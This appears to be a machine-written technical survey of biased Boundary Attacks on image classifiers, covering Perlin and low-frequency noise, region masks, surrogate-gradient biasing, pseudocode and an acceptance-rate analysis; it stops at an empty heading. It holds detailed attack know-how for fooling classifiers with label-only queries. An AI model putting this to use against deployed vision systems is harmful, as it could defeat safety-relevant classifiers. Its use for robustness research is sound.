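# Biased and Prior-Guided Sampling in Boundary Attacks on Image Classifiers

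## Background: the Boundary Attack and the cost of random steps

The Boundary Attack fools an image classifier when the attacker can see only the label it assigns. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the algorithm in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. It starts from an image that already gets a wrong label, usually one that looks nothing like the original, and takes a long random walk towards the original, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong. The walk ends at an image that a person can hardly tell from the original but that the classifier still mislabels.

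According to Brendel and colleagues, the attacker has to run the classifier about 1.2 million times per image for the Boundary Attack to converge. Many of those runs test random steps that fail. Later researchers tried to reduce the number of runs by drawing the steps from a better distribution, such as one that favours smooth patterns over pixel-by-pixel noise.

### Adversarial examples and hard-label access

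An adversarial example is an input that looks ordinary to a person but is designed to make a model err. The difference between it and the original input is called the perturbation. Brendel and colleagues give the example of VGG-19, a standard image classifier, which correctly classifies a photograph of a tiger cat but labels it a bus after slight changes to the pixel values.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack can be much harder because it must produce a specific label the attacker chose beforehand. In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) point out that a classifier with many classes has some that are similar, such as Egyptian cat and Persian cat, so an untargeted attack may be very easy.

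An attacker's method depends on their access to the model. An attacker with full ("white-box") access can compute the model's gradient, which gives the change across all pixels that increases the error fastest. An attacker who receives a probability for each class can estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and measuring how the probabilities change. In the hard-label setting, also called decision-based, the attacker submits one image per query and receives only its top label. The strict definition in *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also rules out access to the architecture, parameters, scores or training data, and requires the attack to finish within a fixed number of queries.

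An attacker may also have a surrogate model, a second classifier whose gradients are fully available, though the original Boundary Attack does not use one. Adversarial examples made for one model often fool another, which Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, call transferability. An attack can rely on transfer alone and build the image without querying the target, but Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, call the success rate of such attacks inconsistent.

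Ma and colleagues write the attacker's goal as an optimisation problem. For an original image $x$, find

$$\min_{x'} \|x' - x\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi(x') = 1,$$

where $\Phi(x')$ is 1 if the label is wrong (or, in a targeted attack, if it is the chosen one) and 0 otherwise. The L2 distance $\|x' - x\|_2$ is the square root of the summed squared differences over all colour values of all pixels. The trouble lies in $\Phi$. It is flat nearly everywhere and jumps only at the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the label changes, so a query far from that surface gives no hint of which way to go. Hence the walk along the boundary.

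### One iteration of the walk

The attacker needs a starting image that is already adversarial. For an untargeted attack, Brendel and colleagues draw every pixel value at random between 0 and 255 and draw again if the classifier returns the correct label. For a targeted attack, they take any image that the classifier puts in the target class. Later implementations add a short binary search along the straight line from the starting image to the original, so that the walk starts close to the boundary. In Brunner and colleagues' implementation, this search typically takes fewer than 10 queries.

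Let $z$ be the current adversarial image and $D = \|z - x\|_2$ its distance from the original. One iteration then runs as follows.

1. Draw Gaussian noise $\eta$, with a separate random number for every colour value of every pixel. Scale it to length $\delta D$ and add it to the current image: $p = z + \delta D\,\eta/\|\eta\|_2$.
2. Project the result back onto the sphere of radius $D$ around the original: $s = x + D\,(p - x)/\|p - x\|_2$. The image has now moved sideways without coming closer or drifting away. This is the orthogonal step.
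3. Move a little towards the original: $c = s - \varepsilon\,(s - x)$, which leaves a distance of $(1-\varepsilon)D$. This is the source step.
4. Submit $c$ to the classifier, with its values clipped to the valid range. If it is adversarial, it replaces $z$. If not, $z$ stays where it is and the next iteration draws fresh noise.

Because $z$ never leaves the adversarial region, the attacker can stop at any time and still hold a working adversarial example.

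The orthogonal step does not itself bring the image closer to the original. It is needed because a move straight towards the original from a point right at the boundary will usually cross into the region of the correct label. The direction of the sideways move is a guess at where the adversarial region extends closer to the original. Brunner and colleagues picture that region as a cone, where a good sideways move leads deeper inside and so leaves room for the source step, while a bad one uses a query without making progress.

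Brunner and colleagues use $\varepsilon = 0.002$, so each accepted iteration shortens the distance to the original image by 0.2%, and halving it takes about 350 accepted iterations. If one query in ten leads to an accepted iteration, halving the distance takes about 3,500 queries.

### Step sizes and the 50% rule

The only two parameters that matter much are the relative sizes of the orthogonal step, δ, and the source step, ε. Brendel and colleagues adjust both as the walk proceeds, and they check whether the image is still adversarial after each of the two steps. If δ is small enough, the boundary looks flat at that scale. Each sideways move that lands on the adversarial side then has a mirror image that lands on the other side, and Gaussian noise produces the two equally often, so about 50% of orthogonal steps should remain adversarial. If the rate is far below 50%, the boundary bends within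 the reach of the step and δ has to shrink. If it is 50% or above, δ can grow.

A similar rule governs ε, whose largest workable value depends on the angle of the boundary near the current image. Close to the original, the boundary typically flattens and ε has to become very small. The attack has converged when ε approaches zero. In Foolbox, the library that contains the reference implementation, both step sizes start at 0.01 and change by a factor of 1.5. The walk stops after 25,000 steps or once ε falls below $10^{-7}$.

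This rule affects how to interpret an acceptance rate. It tunes δ so that about half of the orthogonal steps fail, even when the attack is working well. A better proposal distribution therefore mainly allows larger steps toward the original image after the orthogonal steps. With fixed step sizes, the same improvement raises the acceptance rate instead.

Both of the main biased variants depart from the original rule. Brunner and colleagues found that in runs of under 15,000 queries, the success statistics were too noisy to rely on, and adaptation did more harm than good. They set δ to 0.05 and ε to 0.002, shrink both as failures accumulate, and restore them after a success or after 50 failures in a row. Fifty failures in a row occurred often with unbiased noise but very rarely with smooth Perlin noise. Beyond about 10,000 queries, their scheme wastes samples by returning to large steps too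 often.

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, fix δ at 0.2 for their low-frequency variant and adapt only ε. This lets them drop the separate check after the orthogonal step, so each iteration uses one query, compared with two for their unbiased baseline. Any comparison of query counts between the two attacks therefore includes a reduction unrelated to frequency.

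### What counts as success

The walk begins at an adversarial image, so a success rate that counted wrong labels would be 100% before the first step. Success therefore has to mean reaching a small distance from the original image within a query budget, because even a very inefficient walk may get there given enough queries. Brunner and colleagues allow 15,000 queries, arguing that an attack that needs millions of queries, and perhaps hours, may not be feasible. More recent budgets are tighter. Yuan and colleagues report results at 500 to 5,000 queries, though they bound the largest change to any single value rather than the L2 distance.

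Raw L2 distances are awkward to compare between image sizes, since a larger image has more values to sum over. Dividing by the square root of the number of colour values gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the typical change per value on a scale from 0 to 1. For a square colour image of side $d$ and an L2 distance $\rho$,

$$\text{RMSE} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{3}\,d}.$$

Two thresholds recur in the experiments on priors:

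| | Brunner and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | targeted | untargeted |
| Classifier | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 |
| Image size | 299 × 299 | 224 × 224 |
| Colour values | 268,203 | 150,528 |
| L2 threshold | 25.89 | 12.27 |
| Mean squared error | 0.0025 | 0.001 |
| RMSE | 0.05 | 0.032 |
| Query budget | 15,000 | 30,000 |

On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, the two limits allow a typical change of about 13 and 8 levels per value. The first limit is therefore about 1.6 times as lenient per value, although its L2 distance is more than twice as large. Applied to the larger images, the stricter per-value limit would correspond to an L2 distance of about 16.4. The query counts still cannot be compared directly, because one attack is targeted and the other is not.

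The figure of 1.2 million queries also depends on the choice of threshold, since Brendel and colleagues ran the attack to convergence. They measured it on ResNet-50 and averaged over 20 images. In the same test, the white-box attack of Carlini and Wagner needed 16,000 runs of the network and as many gradient computations, while DeepFool, also white-box, needed 7 runs and 37 gradient computations. The Boundary Attack's perturbations were very small, with a median mean squared error of $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$, compared with $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ for Carlini and Wagner and $0.75 \times 10^{-7}$ for DeepFool.

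Few attackers need such a small perturbation. The threshold of 0.001 is ten thousand times larger in squared error, and the unbiased attack of Guo and colleagues reached it on ResNet-50 after a median of 4,020 queries, counting successful runs only. A prior could therefore save far fewer queries than the headline figure suggests, at least for untargeted attacks. The potential saving is still a few thousand queries per image, and the distribution of query counts has a heavy tail, with many images requiring far more than the median under the unbiased walk.

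### The proposal distribution

Brendel and colleagues write that the algorithm's efficiency "crucially depends on the proposal distribution", the distribution from which each random step is drawn. In principle, they want the most random distribution that satisfies three constraints: the perturbed image stays within the valid pixel range, the step has relative size δ, and the step reduces the distance by the fraction ε. Sampling from that distribution is difficult in practice, so they use the Gaussian draw, projection and inward move instead.

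The Gaussian draw samples each pixel independently of its neighbours, and after scaling, all directions on the sphere are equally likely. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the space has 150,528 dimensions. In photographs, adjacent pixels tend to have similar colours. Brunner and colleagues take this as a strong sign that independent noise produces images unlike any natural one, which defences can then detect or filter out. This is a reasonable motive for trying smoother noise, but experiments are needed to show whether smooth directions are more often adversarial.

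Brendel and colleagues were surprised that such a simple distribution worked at all. They suggested learning a better one for a given model, or conditioning the distribution on which recent proposals had succeeded.

Brunner and colleagues mention that an attack can act on a belief about which directions are promising by biasing the sampling distribution or by constraining the search space. Biasing the distribution makes some directions more likely but leaves every direction possible. They bias their samples toward a surrogate gradient in this way, so a misleading surrogate slows the walk without stopping it. Constraining the space gives some directions a probability of zero, as when Guo and colleagues build their noise from low-frequency cosine waves alone.

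The restriction can save many queries if good directions are dense in the remaining subspace. If they are not, the walk can get stuck at a distance that further queries cannot reduce. Guo and colleagues tested this risk with a white-box attack, which avoids the inefficiency of random search. The attack succeeded on every image when it could use all 150,528 dimensions, but on 56% when confined to the 147 lowest-frequency ones.

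In practice, biasing the sampling can be hard to distinguish from restricting it. A generator that produces only smooth noise effectively rules out sharp patterns, even where Brunner and colleagues describe it as a bias.

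## How the four priors enter the sampler

All four priors change the random direction η that the walk tries next. The projection onto the sphere, the source step, the query and the accept-or-reject rule stay as Brendel and colleagues designed them. None of the priors needs extra queries to the target, although a surrogate gradient takes computing time on the attacker's machine.

The Low-frequency Boundary Attack (LF-BA) of Guo and colleagues uses a single prior, noise built from low-frequency cosine waves. The Biased Boundary Attack (BBA) of Brunner and colleagues draws Perlin noise and biases it towards a surrogate gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Brunner, 2022) describes the BBA as having a third prior, a region mask.

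The BBA turns a noise pattern $r$ into a sideways direction in the same way whatever generator produced it. Let $u = (x - z)/D$ be the source direction, the unit vector from the current image $z$ to the original $x$. The attack removes the part of the pattern that lies along $u$ and rescales the rest to length 1:

$$\eta = \frac{r - (r \cdot u)\,u}{\|r - (r \cdot u)\,u\|_2}.$$

The correction is tiny for Gaussian noise, because a random unit vector in the 268,203 dimensions of a 299 × 299 colour image has a typical component of only $1/\sqrt{268203} \approx 0.002$ along any fixed direction. Smooth noise can have a larger component along $u$, because the difference between two photographs is also largely smooth.

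### Perlin noise

Perlin noise comes from computer graphics, where it generates natural-looking textures such as cloud or marble. Brunner and colleagues hoped it would get past defences that filter out noise. They had also seen that adversarial examples that still worked after rotation and rescaling seemed to contain very little high-frequency noise, and they guessed that frequency alone might decide how robust a perturbation is. The argument about filters applies only to defended models, so it gives no reason to expect an attack to need fewer queries on a classifier without a filter.

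Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, summarise how to compute the noise value at one pixel:

1. Lay a square lattice over the image and write the pixel's position as $(a, b)$ in lattice units. The pixel falls in a cell whose four corners are the lattice points $(i, j)$ with $i \in \{\lfloor a \rfloor, \lfloor a \rfloor + 1\}$ and $j \in \{\lfloor b \rfloor, \lfloor b \rfloor + 1\}$.
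2. Look up a pseudo-random unit vector for each corner, its gradient: $g_{ij} = G[Q[Q[i] + j]]$. Here $Q$ is a shuffled table of integers and $G$ is a fixed list of unit vectors.
3. For each corner, take the dot product of its gradient with the offset from that corner to the pixel, $g_{ij} \cdot (a - i,\; b - j)$.
4. Blend the four results, first along one axis and then along the other, with the weights $s(a - \lfloor a \rfloor)$ and $s(b - \lfloor b \rfloor)$, where $s(t) = 6t^5 - 15t^4 + 10t^3$.

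The offset in step 3 is zero at the corner, so the noise is zero at every lattice point. Between the points it rises and falls, which gives light and dark blobs about as wide as a cell. The polynomial $s$ increases from 0 to 1 and is flat at both ends, so neighbouring cells join without a visible crease.

The randomness comes from the table $Q$, which has 256 entries in the BBA. Brunner and colleagues shuffle it on every call, so each call gives every lattice point a new gradient and the image a new pattern of the same coarseness. For a colour image, they draw a separate pattern for each channel from its own shuffled table. The result replaces the Gaussian sample and goes through the projection and rescaling above.

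A single parameter, the lattice frequency, sets how smooth the pattern is. If it counts the cells along one side of the image, a frequency of 32 on a 299-pixel image gives cells about 9 pixels wide. A frequency of 1 gives a few blobs that cover the whole image, and at 128 the pattern looks much like Gaussian noise. Brunner expected very low frequencies to leave too few degrees of freedom and very high ones to offer little advantage over Gaussian noise.

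The construction shows how few degrees of freedom there are. Steps 3 and 4 are linear in the gradients, and each gradient has two coordinates. As long as the lattice stays in place, all the patterns it can produce therefore lie in a space with at most two dimensions per lattice point and colour channel. For a single layer of noise on a 299 × 299 image, this gives:

| Lattice frequency | Cell width (pixels) | Lattice points | Dimensions, at most |
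|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 4 | 24 |
| 8 | 37 | 81 | 486 |
| 20 | 15 | 441 | 2,646 |
| 32 | 9.3 | 1,089 | 6,534 |
| 128 | 2.3 | 16,641 | 99,846 |

Shuffling the table changes the gradients but does not move the lattice, so Perlin noise at a fixed frequency restricts the search to a small subspace. Brunner and colleagues used a frequency of 20 on ImageNet and 5 on the 64 × 64 images of a 2018 competition, which gives cells of similar width in pixels. Brunner later compared the powers of two from 1 to 128 and chose 32. Another version in the thesis draws a new frequency for every step, which loosens the restriction because lattices with different spacings produce different sets of patterns.

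Perlin noise is not always smooth in the adversarial-examples literature. Co and colleagues control it through a wavelength for each axis and a number of octaves, which are extra layers that each double the frequency of the last:

$$S(a,b) = \sum_{n=1}^{\Omega} p\!\left(\frac{2^{n-1}a}{\lambda_a},\; \frac{2^{n-1}b}{\lambda_b}\right),$$

where $p$ is the basic noise function, $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_b$ are the wavelengths, $\Omega$ is the number of octaves, and $a$ and $b$ are now in pixels. They then pass the result through a sine function to produce sharp bands with many edges. They use these patterns as ready-made perturbations that fool a model on many images at once. Their success rates are therefore weak evidence about the smooth steps of the BBA.

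### Low-frequency cosine waves

Guo and colleagues start from JPEG compression, which exploits the fact that most of a photograph's content sits in its low frequencies, while high frequencies often carry noise. They think it plausible that convolutional networks learn to respond mainly to low-frequency patterns, since those patterns identify the class. If so, a random low-frequency change should be more likely to alter the label than a random change of the same size across all frequencies. Unlike the argument about filters, this one implies that low-frequency sampling should also reduce queries on undefended models.

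The discrete cosine transform (DCT) writes each colour channel of a $d \times d$ image as a weighted sum of $d^2$ cosine patterns. Pattern $(j_1, j_2)$ completes $j_1$ half-waves down the image and $j_2$ half-waves across it, so small indices mean slow variation. LF-BA draws its noise in three steps:

1. Draw an independent Gaussian value $v_{j_1,j_2}$ for each of the lowest $rd \times rd$ coefficients, where $r$ is the frequency ratio.
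2. Set all other coefficients to zero.
3. Apply the inverse transform to return to pixels:

$$\eta_{i_1,i_2} = \sum_{j_1=0}^{rd-1}\sum_{j_2=0}^{rd-1} N_{j_1}N_{j_2}\,v_{j_1,j_2}\cos\!\left[\tfrac{\pi}{d}\!\left(i_1+\tfrac12\right)j_1\right]\cos\!\left[\tfrac{\pi}{d}\!\left(i_2+\tfrac12\right)j_2\right],$$

with $N_0 = \sqrt{1/d}$ and $N_j = \sqrt{2/d}$ for all other $j$. The attack repeats this independently for each colour channel.

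The factors $N_j$ make the transform preserve lengths, so the noise image has the same L2 norm as its coefficients. All directions within the low-frequency subspace are then equally likely. At $r = 1$ the subspace is the whole image space, and the method samples the same Gaussian noise as the original attack.

A 224 × 224 colour image has $3 \times 224^2 = 150{,}528$ dimensions. With $r = 1/8$, the attack keeps $224/8 = 28$ frequencies along each axis, which leaves $3 \times 28^2 = 2{,}352$ coefficients, or 1/64 of the total. The highest remaining frequency has a period of about 17 pixels. The Perlin lattice of frequency 20 allows at most 2,646 dimensions, so the two generators restrict the search to a similar degree, but the spectrum of LF-BA noise has a sharp cutoff, while that of Perlin noise tails off gradually.

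The best ratio varies between images, so Guo and colleagues select it during the attack with a procedure called Hyperband. They start several runs at each of the ratios 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, then stop the less successful half of the runs after every 500 iterations until only one ratio is left. Every run queries the target model, so even with one run per ratio, the two rounds of selection would use $4 \times 500 + 2 \times 500 = 3{,}000$ queries. The source step ε starts at 0.01.

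### High frequencies left over from the starting image

A walk that takes only low-frequency steps can still end with a perturbation that contains high frequencies. The perturbation is $z - x$, which starts as the difference between the starting image and the original. LF-BA starts from random noise, and at $r = 1/8$ about 63/64 of that noise's energy lies above the cutoff. The sideways steps cannot cancel this high-frequency energy, because they contain nothing above the cutoff.

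What they can do is dilute it. Call the high-frequency part of the perturbation $h$. A sideways step of length $\delta D$ at right angles to $z - x$ stretches the perturbation by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and the projection onto the sphere shrinks everything back by the same factor. The source step then shrinks it by $1-\varepsilon$. Leaving aside the clipping of pixel values, one accepted iteration turns $h$ into

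$$h' = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}\;h.$$

The pattern in $h$ stays the same, and only its amplitude shrinks. Each accepted iteration multiplies the length of the whole perturbation by $1-\varepsilon$ and divides the high-frequency share of that length by $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$.

How quickly the high-frequency share falls depends on the step sizes. With the LF-BA values of δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, halving the distance takes about 69 accepted iterations and reduces the share to about a quarter of its starting value. With the BBA's smaller steps, halving the distance takes about 350 iterations and leaves about 65% of the share.

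A targeted BBA run starts from a photograph of the target class, often at an L2 distance of more than 100, and has to get below 25.89. Halving the distance twice at the standard step sizes would leave roughly 40% of the original high-frequency share. The BBA also cuts both step sizes after failures, which further slows the dilution of that share relative to progress. Edges and textures from the starting photograph can therefore survive in the finished adversarial example even if every random step was smooth, so its spectrum doesn't reliably show which frequencies helped the search.

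### The region mask

In a targeted attack, the walk gradually blends an image of the target class into the original image. The two images may already look alike in some places, such as a patch of sky in the same corner. Brunner argues that changing those pixels is wasteful because a later step would have to undo the change. The mask therefore concentrates each step on the pixels where the two images still differ.

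The mask is the absolute difference between the current adversarial image and the original, taken separately for every colour value:

$$M = |z - x|, \qquad \eta_{\text{masked}} = \frac{M \odot \eta}{\|M \odot \eta\|_2},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry. The attack recomputes $M$ at each iteration from the current position. Rescaling matters here because the multiplication weakens the step in most places. Bringing it back to full length makes the changes larger in the regions that the mask favours, at the same overall step size.

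Take an image of four grey pixels, with values from 0 to 1:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original $x$ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Current image $z$ | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Mask $M$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Random direction $\eta$ | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Product $M \odot \eta$ | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| After rescaling | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0.17 | −0.17 |

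The product has length $\sqrt{0.085} \approx 0.292$, and dividing by that gives the last row. Masking raises the first two pixels' share of the step's squared length from half to 94%. The masked step is still at right angles to $z - x$, but only because the numbers in this example happen to cancel. In general the mask tilts the step slightly towards or away from the original, so the attack has to project it again.

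A pixel that already matches the original has a mask value of zero, so a fully masked step leaves it alone. The source step does too, as there is no difference left to shrink. With nothing else to move it, that pixel is fixed for the rest of the run. Brunner also defines a mask strength $s$ between 0 and 1, which blends the masked and unmasked directions:

$$\eta_s = \frac{\eta + s\,(\eta_{\text{masked}} - \eta)}{\|\eta + s\,(\eta_{\text{masked}} - \eta)\|_2}.$$

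Any value below 1 lets every pixel move, but full strength worked best in Brunner's tests and became the default.

As a side effect, the mask can concentrate a pixel's changes in one colour channel. If a pixel is already close to the original in red and green but far off in blue, nearly all further changes to it will be in blue, which can reinforce the difference. Over thousands of steps this produces a few bright blobs that stand out even when the L2 distance is small. Brunner tried a grey mask, which gives all three channels of a pixel the largest of their differences. This made the blobs less noticeable, but the attack needed more queries.

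Masking also makes the steps less smooth. The difference between two photographs has sharp edges, and multiplying a smooth Perlin pattern by it copies those edges into the step. A BBA run with both priors is therefore not a strictly low-frequency attack, and its reduction in queries cannot be attributed to low frequencies alone.

### Surrogate gradients

A pure transfer attack fails if the adversarial regions of the surrogate and the target do not match closely enough. Brunner and colleagues reason that the regions may still lie near each other, so the surrogate gradient can help guide the search even when following it alone is unreliable. Some transfer attacks already add a little random sampling around the gradient. The BBA instead relies mainly on random sampling and biases it slightly with the gradient.

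The attack works out the hint as follows:

1. Move a small distance from the current image $z$ towards the original, to a point that should lie just inside the non-adversarial region.
2. At that point, compute the direction that most quickly pushes the surrogate towards the target label.
3. Remove the part of this direction that lies along the source direction $u$, and rescale the rest to length 1. Call the result $\eta_{PG}$.
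4. Mix it with the random direction $\eta$ and rescale:

$$\eta_{\text{biased}} = \frac{(1-w)\,\eta + w\,\eta_{PG}}{\|(1-w)\,\eta + w\,\eta_{PG}\|_2}.$$

The BBA includes Step 1 because gradient attacks normally run in the opposite direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard white-box method, starts at the original image and moves outwards until the label changes, so it computes its gradients on the non-adversarial side of the boundary. The Boundary Attack is always on the adversarial side, where the classifier already returns the target label, so the BBA crosses over briefly to compute the gradient. This uses no query, so the attacker does not check that the point has crossed the target model's boundary.

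Step 3 is needed because the gradient usually points away from the original image, and following it in full would undo the progress of the source steps. The sideways part depends only on $z$, so the attacker can reuse it until the walk moves to a new position.

The weight $w$ controls how strongly the surrogate's gradient biases the search. At $w = 0$ the gradient has no effect, and the noise generator and mask alone determine the step. At $w = 1$ the randomness disappears, and the orthogonal step amounts to one iteration of PGD on the surrogate. If that step fails against the target, the attack can only retry the same direction with a smaller step size. At intermediate values, the samples concentrate around the gradient but still cover the rest of the search space more thinly.

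Brunner and colleagues report that $w \le 0.5$ generally works well, and they used 0.5 both in the competition and on ImageNet. Brunner's later tests, which ran targeted attacks on 200 ImageNet images with a budget of 15,000 queries each, favour much smaller values. With no priors, the attack succeeded on 35% of the images. Adding only the surrogate gradient raised this to 62% at $w = 0.01$ but lowered it to 28% at $w = 0.1$.

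A weight of 0.01 sounds negligible, but it is large compared with what chance provides. If $\eta$ and $\eta_{PG}$ are at right angles, as they nearly are for Gaussian noise, the mixed direction has a component along the gradient of

$$\frac{w}{\sqrt{(1-w)^2 + w^2}}.$$

At $w = 0.01$, each candidate's component along the gradient is about 0.01, roughly five times the typical component of a random direction at this image size, and it always has the same sign. At $w = 0.1$ it is 0.11, nearly 60 times the typical random value. At $w = 0.5$ it is 0.71, which puts every candidate at about 45 degrees to the gradient.

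The two recommendations come from different set-ups. The earlier work used an ImageNet surrogate that had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), while the later tests of $w$ used a normally trained one. Brunner warns that the best value may depend on the combination of classifier, dataset and surrogate, and suggests 0.001 for an unknown target. The limit of 0.5 is best treated as an upper bound on $w$ rather than a default.

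### The attack with all biases on

Brunner gives a separate formula for each prior. The loop below chains them in the order noise, mask, gradient, where `unit(v)` rescales a vector to length 1.

```
z ← image with the target label, moved close to the boundary
while queries remain:
    D ← ‖x − z‖
    u ← (x − z) / D

    r ← Perlin noise, one reshuffled table per colour channel
    η ← unit(r − (r·u) u)

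    M ← |z − x|
    η ← unit(M ⊙ η)

    if z is new since the last gradient:
        q ← surrogate gradient at a point slightly closer to x
        g ← unit(q − (q·u) u)
    η ← unit((1 − w) η + w g)
    η ← unit(η − (η·u) u)          # corrects the tilt from the mask

    δ, ε ← step sizes, reduced after recent failures
    p ← z + δ D η                  # orthogonal step
    s ← x + D (p − x) / ‖p − x‖    # back onto the sphere
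    c ← clip(s − ε (s − x))        # source step
    if target_model(c) = target label:    # the only query
        z ← c
```

In this order, the gradient enters after the mask, so it can still move pixels that the mask has frozen. Setting $w = 0$ and every entry of $M$ to 1 leaves a walk that uses only Perlin noise. Replacing the Perlin sample with Gaussian noise then gives the original proposal distribution, and replacing it with an inverse DCT of low-frequency coefficients gives the LF-BA distribution.

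## Theory: when a biased proposal is accepted more often

A prior saves queries only if its directions suit the decision boundary better than uniform noise does. If the boundary is flat within reach of one step, a short calculation gives the gain. The formula is an illustration, not a published result, and its input values are assumptions. It extends a geometric argument from *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020). *SurFree* justifies the flat boundary with earlier experimental evidence that the boundaries of deep networks are smooth and curve only slightly.

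### One sideways step at a flat boundary

Let the current image $z$ lie exactly on the boundary, and let $v = (z - x)/D$ be the unit vector from the original to it. The boundary normal $n$ has a part along $v$ and a part across it:

$$n = c\,v + s\,t, \qquad s = \sqrt{1-c^2}.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine of the angle between $n$ and $v$, and $t$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $v$. The best sideways step is along $t$, because that leads most directly into the adversarial region. The attacker doesn't know $t$ and has to guess it.

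The cosine also measures how much of the perturbation is unnecessary. If the boundary is flat, its nearest point is at distance $cD$ from the original, so at $c = 0.03$ the perturbation is about 33 times as long as necessary.

The orthogonal step, the projection and the source step together produce the candidate

$$x + (1-\varepsilon)\,D\,\frac{v + \delta\eta}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}.$$

Write $a = \eta \cdot t$ for the alignment of the random direction with the ideal one. For small steps, the candidate is adversarial if

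$$\delta s\,a \;\ge\; c\left(\varepsilon + \frac{\delta^2}{2}\right).$$

The left side is the depth gained by moving sideways. The right side is the depth lost, where ε comes from the source step and δ²/2 from projecting the image back onto the sphere.

Maho and colleagues derive the exact version of this condition for a single random direction. They also find the sideways angle that gives a candidate its best chance of success for a chosen reduction in distance. For small steps, this angle is $\delta = \sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ in the notation of the walk. For ε = 0.002 that gives δ ≈ 0.063, close to the 0.05 that Brunner and colleagues chose. The original setting of 0.01 for both step sizes requires about 15 times as much alignment as their values do. This fits their observation that with the new values, candidates succeeded more often and the attack got stuck less often.

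### The acceptance formula

Now draw η uniformly from the directions in a subspace of dimension $m$. Let ρ be the share of $t$, measured as squared length, that lies in the subspace. The alignment $a$ is then close to normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance $\rho/m$, and the probability of acceptance is about

$$P \approx \Phi\!\left(-\,\frac{c\,(\varepsilon + \delta^2/2)\,\sqrt{m}}{\delta\, s\,\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

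where Φ now stands for the normal distribution function.

With the BBA's step sizes, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.002, on a 299 × 299 colour image (268,203 dimensions), and assuming $c/s = 0.03$, a candidate needs an alignment of at least 0.00195. The alignment of a random direction has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{268203} \approx 0.00193$, so the threshold is about one standard deviation, which a random candidate reaches 16% of the time. The other columns show the same calculation at larger and smaller distances from the original.

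| Proposal | $c/s = 0.01$ | $c/s = 0.03$ | $c/s = 0.1$ | $c/s = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 268,203 dimensions | 37% | 16% | 0.04% | practically 0 |
| 64 times fewer, ρ = 1 | 48% | 45% | 34% | 10% |
| 64 times fewer, ρ = 1/4 | 47% | 40% | 20% | 0.6% |
| 64 times fewer, ρ = 1/64 | 37% | 16% | 0.04% | practically 0 |

Sampling from a subspace with 64 times fewer dimensions raises the acceptance rate from 16% to 45% if the subspace contains all of $t$, and to 40% if it contains a quarter of the squared norm of $t$. If it contains 1/64 of the squared norm, the rate stays at 16%.

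The formula also shows that the acceptance rate can fall below 50% even when the boundary is flat. Setting ε to zero in the example gives 35%. The projection lowers the rate because the sphere curves away from the direction of the step. This qualifies the 50% rule of Brendel and colleagues, which treats a much lower rate as a sign of a curved boundary.

### The break-even condition

The dimension and the share enter the formula only through the ratio $m/\rho$, which works as an effective dimension. With $N$ dimensions in total, a subspace helps only if

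$$\rho > \frac{m}{N},$$

that is, only if it holds more than its proportional share of the normal's sideways part. A subspace chosen at random holds just its share on average, so reducing the dimension is worthless in itself. Low-frequency sampling can save queries on an undefended classifier only if the normal leans towards low frequencies.

*QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proves a parallel result for attacks that estimate the normal from a batch of labelled perturbations. The expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is proportional to $\rho'\sqrt{B/m}$, where $B$ is the number of queries in the batch and $\rho'$ is the length, not the squared length, of the gradient's projection onto the subspace. For a random subspace, $\rho'$ is about $\sqrt{m/N}$, so the subspace gives no advantage. In the paper's experiments, a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions reached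 $\rho' = 0.5$. It therefore captured a quarter of the gradient's squared length, four times what a random subspace of that size would be expected to capture. Li and colleagues report that this raises the expected cosine from about 0.02 to about 0.06, although their formula gives only a doubling, to about 0.04. With the same subspace, the acceptance formula gives a rate of 31% in the worked example, up from 16%.

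Neither Perlin noise nor the region mask samples a subspace uniformly, but the condition extends to them. What matters is the average of $(\eta \cdot t)^2$, which has to exceed $1/N$. For a mask applied to Gaussian noise, and ignoring the small correction that keeps the step sideways, the average is

$$\frac{\sum_i M_i^2\, t_i^2}{\sum_i M_i^2}.$$

The mask therefore helps if the pixels where the two images differ are also the pixels to which the classifier is most sensitive. Brunner's argument that changes in matching regions are wasted does not establish this. A classifier might depend heavily on a region where the images agree, and the mask would then exclude some of the best directions.

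Restricting the walk to a subspace also limits how close it can get to the original image. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) gives bounds showing that, in a random $m$-dimensional subspace of the $N$-dimensional input space, the distance to a flat or nearly flat boundary is roughly $\sqrt{N/m}$ times the unrestricted minimum. With 64 times fewer dimensions, the nearest adversarial image is about eight times as far away. If the subspace instead captures a quarter of the boundary normal's squared length, the distance is only about twice the minimum.

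This limit affects the walk gradually, because the share ρ falls during the run. Each accepted step turns $v$ towards the part of the normal that the subspace contains, so the remaining sideways part lies increasingly outside the subspace. At the closest image the subspace allows, ρ reaches zero. The table's rows with a fixed ρ = 1/4 are therefore too optimistic for the late stages of a run.

### Why progress slows near the original

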